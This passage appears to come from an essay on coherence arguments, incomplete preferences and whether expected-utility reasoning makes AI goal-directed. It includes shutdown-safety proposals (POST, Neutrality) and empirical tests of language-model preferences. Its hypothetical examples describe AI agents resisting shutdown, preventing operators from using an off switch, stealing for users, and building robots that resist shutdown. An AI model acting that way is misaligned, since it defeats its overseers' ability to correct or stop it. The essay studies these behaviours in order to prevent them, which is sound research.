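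Gustafsson has a version of the pump in which the agent's preferences force the loss. He assumes, as in his other pumps, that only the options still open matter. It then can't be irrational to take the reduced egg instead of the album, even though the agent once had the whole egg. Yet the two swaps together are irrational, so the mistake must be the first swap. Gustafsson generalizes this into a requirement to keep an option when the alternative is a choice between a worse version of it and something the agent can't compare with it, and then uses the requirement to build a forced loss. Thornley replies that a forecast about AI needs a different premise, that advanced AI systems will in fact ignore the options they have turned down; it is easy to imagine a system that remembers them.

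Some critics said that Thornley's definition of a coherence theorem is too narrow. If an agent has complete and transitive preferences and avoids dominated strategies, it acts as if it maximized expected utility. This is a theorem, and plain-English summaries often leave out an assumption. Thornley accepts the theorem. The dispute over what to call it matters little for the forecast about advanced AI, because the forecast still requires an argument that such AI will have complete preferences.

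The assumption of foresight is a weaker point in Thornley's argument, since no real agent knows every trade it will meet. An agent might turn down the egg on one occasion and the album on another, and later find that it can have only the egg minus a dollar or the album minus a dollar, both of which the policy forbids. Critics add that an agent with a complete ranking avoids the pump without remembering what it has refused. But closing every gap in a ranking may take far more thought than the decisions justify, and an agent that closes its gaps hastily may end up with circular preferences, which are easier to exploit than gaps.

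### Choosing among whole plans

Thornley's policy still allows one kind of loss. Suppose swapping the egg for the album would lead to an offer of the egg plus a dollar. Someone who keeps the egg at the start hasn't yet turned anything down, so the policy permits this choice, but they miss a free dollar.

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, deals with both cases by having the agent compare plans. At each point, the agent discards any plan that is worse than another still open to it. From the rest, it may pick any plan that isn't worse than one it could have chosen earlier. With the extra dollar on offer, keeping the egg is worse than swapping twice, so the agent ends up with the album or the improved egg. In the original pump, the reduced egg fails the second test because the agent could have kept the whole one. The second test applies only to plans that pass the first,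 so it never makes the agent act against its preferences.

Petersen proves that an agent following this rule neither accepts a sure loss nor passes up a sure gain when it knows in advance what it will face. The result extends to decisions that involve chance. If the agent picks a new acceptable plan at each step, the proof requires that the probability of an event not depend on what the agent plans to do afterward. The proof doesn't need this restriction if the agent uses backward induction. The preferences don't have to be fully transitive, as long as no cycle of "at least as good as" rankings contains a strict preference.

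An agent that avoids losses in this way might, over many such choices, come to behave as though its preferences were complete. This worry is known as trammelling. For example, after swapping the egg for the album, you refuse the egg minus a dollar, just as you would if you preferred the album.

Petersen answers that if the agent can see the whole sequence of choices, it was free to pick any of several plans at the start, and its later choices only carry out the one it picked. A mule that can't compare hay with water becomes predictable once it starts walking toward the hay, but it could have gone toward the water. For choices the agent didn't anticipate, Petersen proves that no gap closes if they bring no new outcomes. If they do bring new outcomes, some gaps can close. But if the outcomes fall into classes such that the agent can compare any two in the same class and no two in different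 classes, its choice will always stay arbitrary among at least as many outcomes as there are classes. For instance, if no sum of money could settle the choice between egg and album, the agent could still choose either the best offer that includes the egg or the best offer that includes the album.

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, objected that Petersen had only defined the problem out of existence. As he understands the rule, the agent picks a plan at the start and from then on acts as if it had complete preferences, so all the trammelling happens in the first moment. An AI might pick a plan in which nobody presses its off switch, and then stop its operators from pressing it. Petersen replied that choosing the album once doesn't reveal a preference for it, because the same agent might take the egg if offered the same choice again. Petersen added that a design for safe shutdown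 would need further conditions anyway. The reply is correct about what the agent prefers, but Wentworth's description is more useful to operators, because they have to deal with the plan their system actually picked.

### A committee that makes deals

Wentworth had earlier proposed modeling an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee of subagents. Each subagent has a utility function and a veto, and the committee trades only when some member gains and none loses. This is the multi-utility form plus a rule that the agent keeps what it has when it can't rank the options. The committee never swaps the egg for the album, so nobody can take its dollar. But it also misses the improved egg, because it would have to accept the album first.

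Later, Wentworth and David Lorell argued that the members of such a committee would gain by agreeing to complete their preferences. For a simple example, suppose the fruit consumer's two utility functions belong to two members, and one of the two trades will come up, each with probability one half. Each member would veto a different trade, so the committee would gain nothing. If they agree in advance to accept whichever trade comes up, each member has an even chance of losing 2 or gaining 10, for an average gain of 4. The consumer will then accept either trade, like someone who values apples and oranges equally.

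More generally, if the members can randomize, any policy that can't be improved for one member without hurting another maximizes some weighted sum of their expected utilities. A committee that makes every worthwhile deal therefore acts as an expected-utility maximizer, although its original preferences don't determine the weights.

Petersen objects that a single agent with incomplete preferences needn't contain subagents who bargain. But even without subagents, an agent that follows the multi-utility rule has a reason to commit itself in advance. Both of its utility functions assign a value of 4 to a coin flip between the two trades, so it prefers the flip to keeping its fruit.

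Lederman questions whether the consumer should prefer the flip. It will leave them with the result of one trade or the other, and they don't prefer either to what they have now. Under Lederman's axiom of Negative Dominance, an agent that prefers one lottery to another must prefer some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. A consumer who obeys this axiom won't prefer the flip to keeping what they have.

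But Lederman proves that Negative Dominance conflicts with independence when preferences are incomplete in the way the consumer's are. Suppose that, with oranges held fixed, the consumer is indifferent between keeping what they have and taking an even chance of gaining or losing four apples, and that the same is true for oranges with apples held fixed.

1. By independence, a lottery with equal chances of gaining four apples, losing four apples, gaining four oranges and losing four oranges is as good as staying put.
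2. Add four oranges to the outcome that loses four apples, and four apples to the outcome that loses four oranges. Both changes are improvements, so the lottery is now better than staying put.
3. Two of the four outcomes now bring four extra oranges, with an average loss of two apples. The other two bring four extra apples, with an average loss of two oranges. Independence allows replacing each pair with its average.
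4. The result is a coin flip between the two original trades, and it must be better than staying put. Negative Dominance says that it isn't.

Relaxing the assumption about even chances to allow for risk aversion doesn't remove the conflict. Lederman shows that a theory can consistently keep Negative Dominance and drop independence. An agent with gaps of this kind can therefore either keep independence, which gives it a reason to make the deals that fill its gaps, or keep Negative Dominance and face the money pumps that work against agents who violate independence.

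### Building gaps in on purpose

In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), Thornley proposed training agents to have incomplete preferences so that they won't resist being switched off. An agent with complete preferences might be exactly indifferent between a short run and a long one, but any small improvement to the long run would give it a reason to resist shutdown, and any small improvement to the short run would give it a reason to seek shutdown. If the agent instead has a preferential gap between the two runs, a small improvement to one is less likely to make the agent prefer it.

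Thornley calls a possible life of the agent, from start to shutdown, a trajectory. He proposes that the agent should have preferences between trajectories of the same length but none between trajectories of different lengths, however good or bad they are. He calls this condition Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST).

On its own this sounds dangerous, since an agent with no preference about when it shuts down might resist half the time. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, answers that a competent agent is never certain when shutdown will come. Every trajectory length has some probability whatever the agent does, so it is choosing between lotteries that cover the same lengths. Using Negative Dominance and two other conditions, he shows that an agent satisfying POST has preferences only between lotteries of this kind. He then assumes that an agent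 won't give anything up to change the odds among things it has no preference between, just as someone who doesn't mind which flavor of ice cream a spinning wheel gives them won't bribe the seller to bias it. So the agent never gives anything up to make one trajectory length more likely than another, a property Thornley calls Neutrality.

Suppose an agent that wants only paperclips can either allow shutdown or resist it. If it allows shutdown, it makes one paperclip and has a 10% chance of surviving to make two more. If it resists, it uses up the first step and makes nothing, but has a 90% chance of surviving to make two. Resisting yields 1.8 paperclips on average and allowing shutdown yields 1.2, so an ordinary maximizer resists. The neutral agent compares the options separately for each lifespan. It allows shutdown because that gives it one paperclip instead of none if its life is short,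 and three instead of two if its life is long.

With some further conditions, including transitivity and a weak form of independence, Thornley proves that the agent chooses the option X with the largest total

u₁(X₁) + u₂(X₂) + …,

where Xₗ is what X yields if the agent's life has length l, and uₗ is its utility function for lives of that length. Ordinary expected utility would multiply each term by the probability of that length. The agent therefore acts like an expected-utility maximizer that is certain it can't affect when it will shut down. Its preferences over the options it meets in use are complete. The gaps matter during training, where they teach it to ignore those probabilities.

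The proof covers only cases in which the agent gives something up by resisting shutdown. Thornley expects this to be true nearly always, because resistance takes time, energy or computing power. One exception is an agent that happens to build its paperclip factory on top of the off switch, and he proposes having several switches to address this.

Ignoring the chance of survival also makes the agent reckless. Suppose it can either earn its user $1 honestly, with a 99% chance of surviving to earn another $100, or steal $2, with a 1% chance of surviving to earn the $100. Honest work yields $100 on average and theft yields $3. But theft pays a dollar more whether or not the agent survives, so the neutral agent steals. Thornley replies that people can shut the agent down and retrain it to dislike stealing, and can do the same for other faults as they find them.

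Commitments made in advance are a further problem. Suppose a coin flip will decide whether the agent's final step earns $0 or $3. People will probably shut the agent down before that step if it will earn $3, and they will let it continue if it will earn nothing. Before the flip, the agent could build a robot that resists shutdown only when the $3 is at stake. With Thornley's numbers, the robot raises the agent's expected earnings in a long life from $2.50 to $3.33 and leaves its earnings in a short life at $2. The agent therefore builds the robot if it is free. Once the coin has landed, though, the agent wouldn't pay to resist. This reversal violates independence, as expected from Lederman's result. Thornley thinks the problem will be small in practice because such commitments are usually costly.

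To train agents this way, researchers lower the reward when an agent repeats the same trajectory length, and prevent it from remembering which lengths it chose before. Its best strategy is then to choose among lengths at random. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland, Roman and colleagues (2026) applied the method to language models and to simple agents that collect coins on a grid, where a button can postpone shutdown. They scored neutrality by how evenly an agent spreads its choices over the available lengths. An even split between two lengths scores 1, and always choosing the same one scores 0. For usefulness, they measured what share of the coins obtainable at each length the agent collected. The grid agents scored close to the maximum on both. In situations unlike their training, agents trained this way were also significantly less likely to give something up to influence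 when shutdown came.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that this measure of usefulness doesn't count a large loss. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in two steps, or a hundred in five if it presses the button. An ordinary agent always presses it, but the neutral agent presses it half the time and so averages 50.5 coins. The neutral agent still gets a perfect score for usefulness because it collects every coin available in a run of either length. The loss has no upper limit, since the longer run could offer any number of coins. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the everyday sense.

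Some of this loss is unavoidable, because the proposal is meant to prevent agents from keeping themselves running longer whenever they would benefit. Thorstad doubts that the proposal is worth this loss. An urgent request to shut down is evidence that continuing would do harm, so an agent that cares about people's wishes has a reason to comply even if it isn't neutral about how long it runs. Thornley's proposal, however, is meant for agents that training has failed to make care about those wishes.

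## Whether maximizing expected utility makes an AI goal-directed

An advanced AI that satisfies all four axioms maximizes expected utility. People worry about such a system because they picture it as goal-directed, meaning that it consistently acts to bring about certain outcomes. A goal-directed system has reason to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off. In 2018 Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, argued that the theorem doesn't show that such an AI is goal-directed, because every possible agent maximizes the expected value of some utility function, including agents that pursue nothing.

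### A utility function for twitching

Every policy maximizes expected utility for some utility function. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action for anything that might have happened so far. A universe-history is everything that happens from start to finish, including the agent's own actions. For any policy, we can define a utility function that assigns 1 to every universe-history in which the agent always acts as the policy says, and 0 to the rest. An agent that follows the policy is certain to get 1, the highest possible utility, however chance events turn out.

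One of Shah's examples is a robot that only twitches, because someone has connected its motors to a random number generator. It does nothing to prevent a breakdown, even though a breakdown would stop the twitching. If it does break down, it still gets a utility of 1, because breaking down at that moment was part of the history. This robot maximizes expected utility, and so does a robot that wants to twitch as much as possible, but the second would be more worrying because it might seize resources to keep itself running.

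Nobody can exploit the random robot either, because it never gives up anything it would rather have kept. For the same reason, behavior that looks like falling for a money pump may not be exploitation. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives the example of someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. They end up where they started with less money, but the airline hasn't exploited them if they wanted the trip. Yudkowsky's pizza diner might likewise enjoy swapping slices.

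Shah also considers a universe in which an AI can predict everything with certainty. The AI would presumably be no less dangerous there. But without uncertainty, the independence and continuity axioms don't apply, and the theorem requires only a consistent ranking of outcomes. Shah finds it hard to believe that transitivity alone could imply that an AI will take over the world.

In a review of the post a year later, Shah wrote that the theorems "simply describe how a goal-directed agent should think" and that people probably will build goal-directed agents. Nobody would bother to build a superintelligent twitching robot, but this follows from facts about the people who build AI, not from any theorem about preferences.

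In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez calls the argument technically sound but thinks it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Another reader looked for that connection in physical limits, arguing that an arbitrary policy would need a table of instructions larger than the universe, so any AI people can build must follow a much simpler rule. Shah replied that random twitching is simple too. Requiring a simple rule therefore excludes most policies, but not all the aimless ones.

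### States and histories

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, defended Shah's conclusion in 2019 by arguing that whether an agent is inconsistent depends on what its preferences are about. If they are about the state of the world at each moment, Omohundro's traveler, who pays to go around three cities in a circle, is inconsistent. But many ordinary aims are not about the state of the world at each moment. For example, you might want at least one person to read your book every year for the next thousand years. You couldn't tell whether this had happened from the state of the world at any one moment, since records can be lost or faked. Similarly, a musician who wants to play a whole song won't be satisfied with playing the last note and falsely remembering the rest.

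Preferences over whole histories can accommodate these aims, but they can also accommodate any sequence of actions. Ngo found that even preferences over states exclude little if we can see only behavior. An agent that is indifferent among all states may do anything, and so may an agent with strange enough beliefs. The traveler also never returns to exactly the same state, because by then the traveler is slightly older and has new memories. People ignore such differences, but no axiom requires an AI to.

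Ngo later found problems with how the post had framed these arguments and rewrote much of it, but kept the conclusion. He favors giving up formal coherence as a way to predict behavior and asking directly whether a system is goal-directed, though he admits that "goal-directed" is a partly subjective term.

### Whether consistency strengthens goals

Grace objects that Shah treats a question about probability as one about logic, since coherence can make some behavior more likely without making any behavior impossible. Grace also argues that a system's own preferences may conflict even though an observer can always invent a utility function that fits what the system did. Such a conflict gives the system a reason to change, even if it looks sensible from outside.

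Suppose an assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and finally takes a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for something no better than the $5 membership. The assistant may have wanted exactly this series of purchases. But if it wants the user to have a good membership and to save money, and weighs these goals inconsistently, it is wasting money by its own standards. Grace compares two couples in parked cars. One couple is happy there, while the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. Only the second couple is likely to settle the argument and drive off.

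Grace expects an agent that repairs its preferences to end up with preferences close to its original ones. For example, an agent might be indifferent to buying a red ball at any price from ten to fifteen blue balls. It is more likely to settle on a price of twelve than to start wanting something unrelated. And since it no longer works against itself, it will pursue whatever it favors more effectively. So greater coherence should usually make an agent more goal-directed.

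The example supports Grace's case less than it seems to. An agent that would rather pay ten than eleven, but has no preference about buying at either price, has a preferential gap, and Petersen's rule lets an agent keep its gaps without accepting a sure loss. The prediction that agents stay close to where they started is also awkward for Grace's case, because if a system mainly cares about how it behaves, for instance about never lying, making it more consistent may only make it more reliably honest. Grace admits not knowing how strong the pressure toward coherence is, and humans still give Allais's answers even though they have had hundreds of thousands of years to become coherent.

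Shah accepted much of this, agreeing that a system with weak or conflicting goals may well develop stronger ones, but doubted that being intelligent implies having any goals at all. It isn't obvious that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, cares about anything, or that a superintelligent expert system would. Grace took a similar position in AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), which finds some pressure toward coherence, and arguably toward goals, in systems that are already at least slightly goal-directed.

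Ngo objected instead that Grace's argument depends on preferences inside the agent, which nobody knows how to identify except through behavior. This brings back Shah's problem. He compared utility to the health points of characters in computer games. Health points are related to health, and you could prove theorems about them, but it doesn't follow that people have them. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that proving doctors should ration care by something like health points would be a great advance. Ngo agreed that such a proof might help doctors decide whom to treat first, but he wouldn't want anyone to use it to design an artificial liver. On this view, utility may help describe an AI's choices and still be a poor guide to how the AI works.

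### Caring only about how things end

John Wentworth and David Lorell make coherence a stronger condition by requiring utility to depend only on the state of the world at one final time. They prove a toy theorem showing that some policies are optimal only if the utility function values all final states equally.

Suppose an agent can move from any state to any other at every step, and its policy is always to stay where it is. If the policy is optimal and the agent starts in state A, then A must be at least as good an end state as any other state B, or the agent would do better by moving to B. The same reasoning applies if it starts in B, so all states must be equally good end states. The policy therefore can't be optimal for an agent that prefers some end states to others.

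A few choices can expose an inconsistency of this kind. *Coherence of Caches and Agents* gives the example of a stored list in which each number should be the sum of the two before it. If three neighboring entries are 3, 5 and 11, the list is inconsistent, whatever the other entries are.

Wentworth's original committee would also stay put if its members disagreed about every pair of states, because someone would veto every move. The toy theorem therefore distinguishes agents that act on a complete ranking of final states from agents that don't, but it doesn't prove that the latter are making a mistake.

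Whether utilities are assigned to states or to histories also affects how an agent with a random utility function is likely to behave. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, proved that if the rewards for states are random, the best policy for a far-sighted agent tends to lead to positions from which it can reach more final states, which resembles seeking power. This tendency disappears if the utilities of complete histories of actions and observations are random, because every action leaves the agent with the same number of possible histories.

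### Training that grades results

In a more recent comment on Shah's post, Yudkowsky wrote that Shah had missed how the argument was meant to work. He argued that training a system based on later results penalizes strategies that go in circles. A system could in principle have a very strong preference for histories full of circular trades, but training would remove that preference because acting on it wastes effort. In his view, this is also why animals mostly behave as if they had ranked desires.

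Another commenter replied that this was a good argument, and also the extra premise Shah had asked for. To predict that AI will be dangerous, you need a reason to think it will care about outcomes, as well as an argument about what a competent agent that cares about outcomes will do. Developers' practice of rewarding AI for succeeding at long tasks may well supply that reason, but this is a forecast about what developers will do, which the rest of the argument can't establish.

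The same commenter imagined a play stock market for high-school students who don't care about play money and only want prices to match their favorite numbers, such as 69 and 666, so they leave easy profits unclaimed. Someone replied that these students would soon run out of money, leaving the market to coherent traders. This is plausible, but it depends on the market giving more influence to whoever has more money. Training likewise favors whatever it rewards. If developers also grade how a system gets its results, for example by penalizing deception even when it works, the system that scores best may have strong preferences about its own conduct.

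### How consistent language models are

Researchers have started to measure language models' preferences, which can test some of these claims. Much of this work builds on *Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, then fitted a utility to each outcome so that the larger the difference in utility, the more likely a model was to choose the outcome with the higher utility. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of preferences formed cycles. In open-ended questions, the models picked the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time.

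A forced choice between A and B can't distinguish indifference from a preferential gap unless someone slightly improves one option and asks again. In either case, the fitting procedure gives every outcome a single number. Low rates of cycling are therefore evidence of transitivity, but they leave completeness mostly untested.

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested all four axioms on several models, including small ones from the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families. To test completeness, they asked each question twice with the options in a different order. A model failed if its choice depended on the order or if it called the options incomparable, but it could answer "Indifferent." To test transitivity, they asked about every pair in a set of three options, such as telling a lie that saves a life, telling a truth that leads to a death, and staying silent with the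 same result.

Models that wrote out their reasoning before answering consistently satisfied the axioms more often than models that answered at once. But counting "Indifferent" as a comparison can be misleading. Asked to choose between $100 today and $105 tomorrow, Qwen3-8B went back and forth about interest rates, repeatedly concluded that it didn't have enough information, and answered "Indifferent." This looks more like a failure to compare the options than a judgment that they are equally good.

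The tests of continuity and independence have a different weakness, because the prompts told the models to maximize their monetary gain. In the continuity test, a model chose between $20 for sure and a gamble on $30 or $10, as the chance of $30 rose from 0 to 100% in steps of five points. It passed if it switched only once. A model can pass by calculating the gamble's average payout, whatever its own preferences are, if it has any.

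In later experiments without that instruction, the reasoning models still tended to maximize expected money. Qwen3-4B switched sharply from the sure amount to the gamble at about the point where the gamble paid more on average. Without reasoning, models often barely changed their choices when the payoffs changed. But when Tak and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B to pretend to be afraid, it almost never gambled, while its choices became only modestly less consistent overall. If a sentence in the prompt can replace one set of fairly consistent preferences with another, consistency within a conversation is weak evidence of a lasting goal.

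Other studies that Andrews reviews also find that consistency depends on the setting. When Chen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 divide budgets between two goods, it averaged above 0.997 on a consistency index with a maximum of 1, higher than human subjects in similar experiments. But in a study by Wen, giving models roles such as economist or biotechnology expert made their budget choices substantially less consistent. Chadwick and colleagues found intransitive preferences in language models that a trader could exploit with a money pump.

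Language models' moral choices are less orderly. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick, all without reasoning. The models judged which of two situations was morally worse. Each situation violated one of seven principles, such as loyalty, fairness or care for people's physical safety, which gave 21 pairs of principles to compare. The study used six sets of situations and presented each in two orders, for 12 tests per model and 60 in all. It recorded the probability that the model assigned to each answer instead of sampling answers.

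In 36 of the 60 tests, a single ranking of the principles matched every choice to which the model gave the higher probability. Random answers to 21 pairs would form a consistent ranking only about once in 400 tries. But the model gave at least 90% probability to every choice that fit the ranking in only 8 tests. GPT-5.2 did best, meeting the looser standard in 10 of its 12 tests and the stricter one in 6.

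Swapping the order of the two situations in each question changed the ranking, or the particular violations of transitivity, in 26 of 30 comparisons. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all its tests, four of the five models appeared to have a consistent ranking, but these averaged rankings matched none from the individual tests. Fitting utilities to pooled answers can therefore make a model look more consistent than it is in any one setting.

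### Whether models work for what they prefer

Even stable preferences would leave Shah's question open, because a model might rank outcomes consistently and do nothing to bring about the ones it prefers. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested this on DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus. Zhou and Ackerman first fitted utilities to each model's choices among outcomes such as saving 60 giant pandas, saving people of a particular nationality or religion, and adopting a particular policy. The utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting.

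Each model then entered imaginary competitions in writing essays, summarizing grant proposals, reporting on technical incidents, and translating from Chinese. The prompt included a promise that a sponsor would pay for a certain outcome if the model's entry won. That outcome was near the top of the model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and near the bottom in the other. Three language models judged the two entries without seeing the sponsor's promise.

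Excluding ties, the entries written for preferred outcomes won 51.2% of the time, a rate indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. But the models could write better entries. When Zhou and Ackerman urged them to try hard, the resulting entries won 76.8% of the time against entries written without the urging, with a reliable improvement in 25 of the 28 combinations. Calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" raised the win rate to 61.2%.

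Zhou and Ackerman checked several other explanations. A larger difference in utility between the two promised outcomes didn't help, and neither did letting the models reason before writing essays. The models wrote no better when promised that 1,000 human lives could be saved than in a competition with no stated prize. An agent that pursued these outcomes would have done its best writing when more lives depended on it.

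The models did respond to some consequences. When winning would fund something harmful, their entries won only 40.5% of the time against entries for a competition with no stated prize, even after Zhou and Ackerman removed outright refusals. The researchers had picked causes that training had probably taught the models to avoid. Disbelief in the sponsor doesn't easily explain why the models ignored the promised rewards, because then they should have ignored the harmful prizes too. A learned aversion to helping with certain things would explain both results better than a general drive toward preferred outcomes.

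Preferences can still influence behavior in other ways. In experiments by Slama and colleagues, which Zhou and Ackerman discuss, models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and what they refused to do, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. Zhou and Ackerman couldn't afford to test the most capable models, and they allow that goals might appear in other settings or in future systems. If Yudkowsky is right about training, the best place to look for goals would be systems rewarded for the results of long tasks, while they carry out such tasks.
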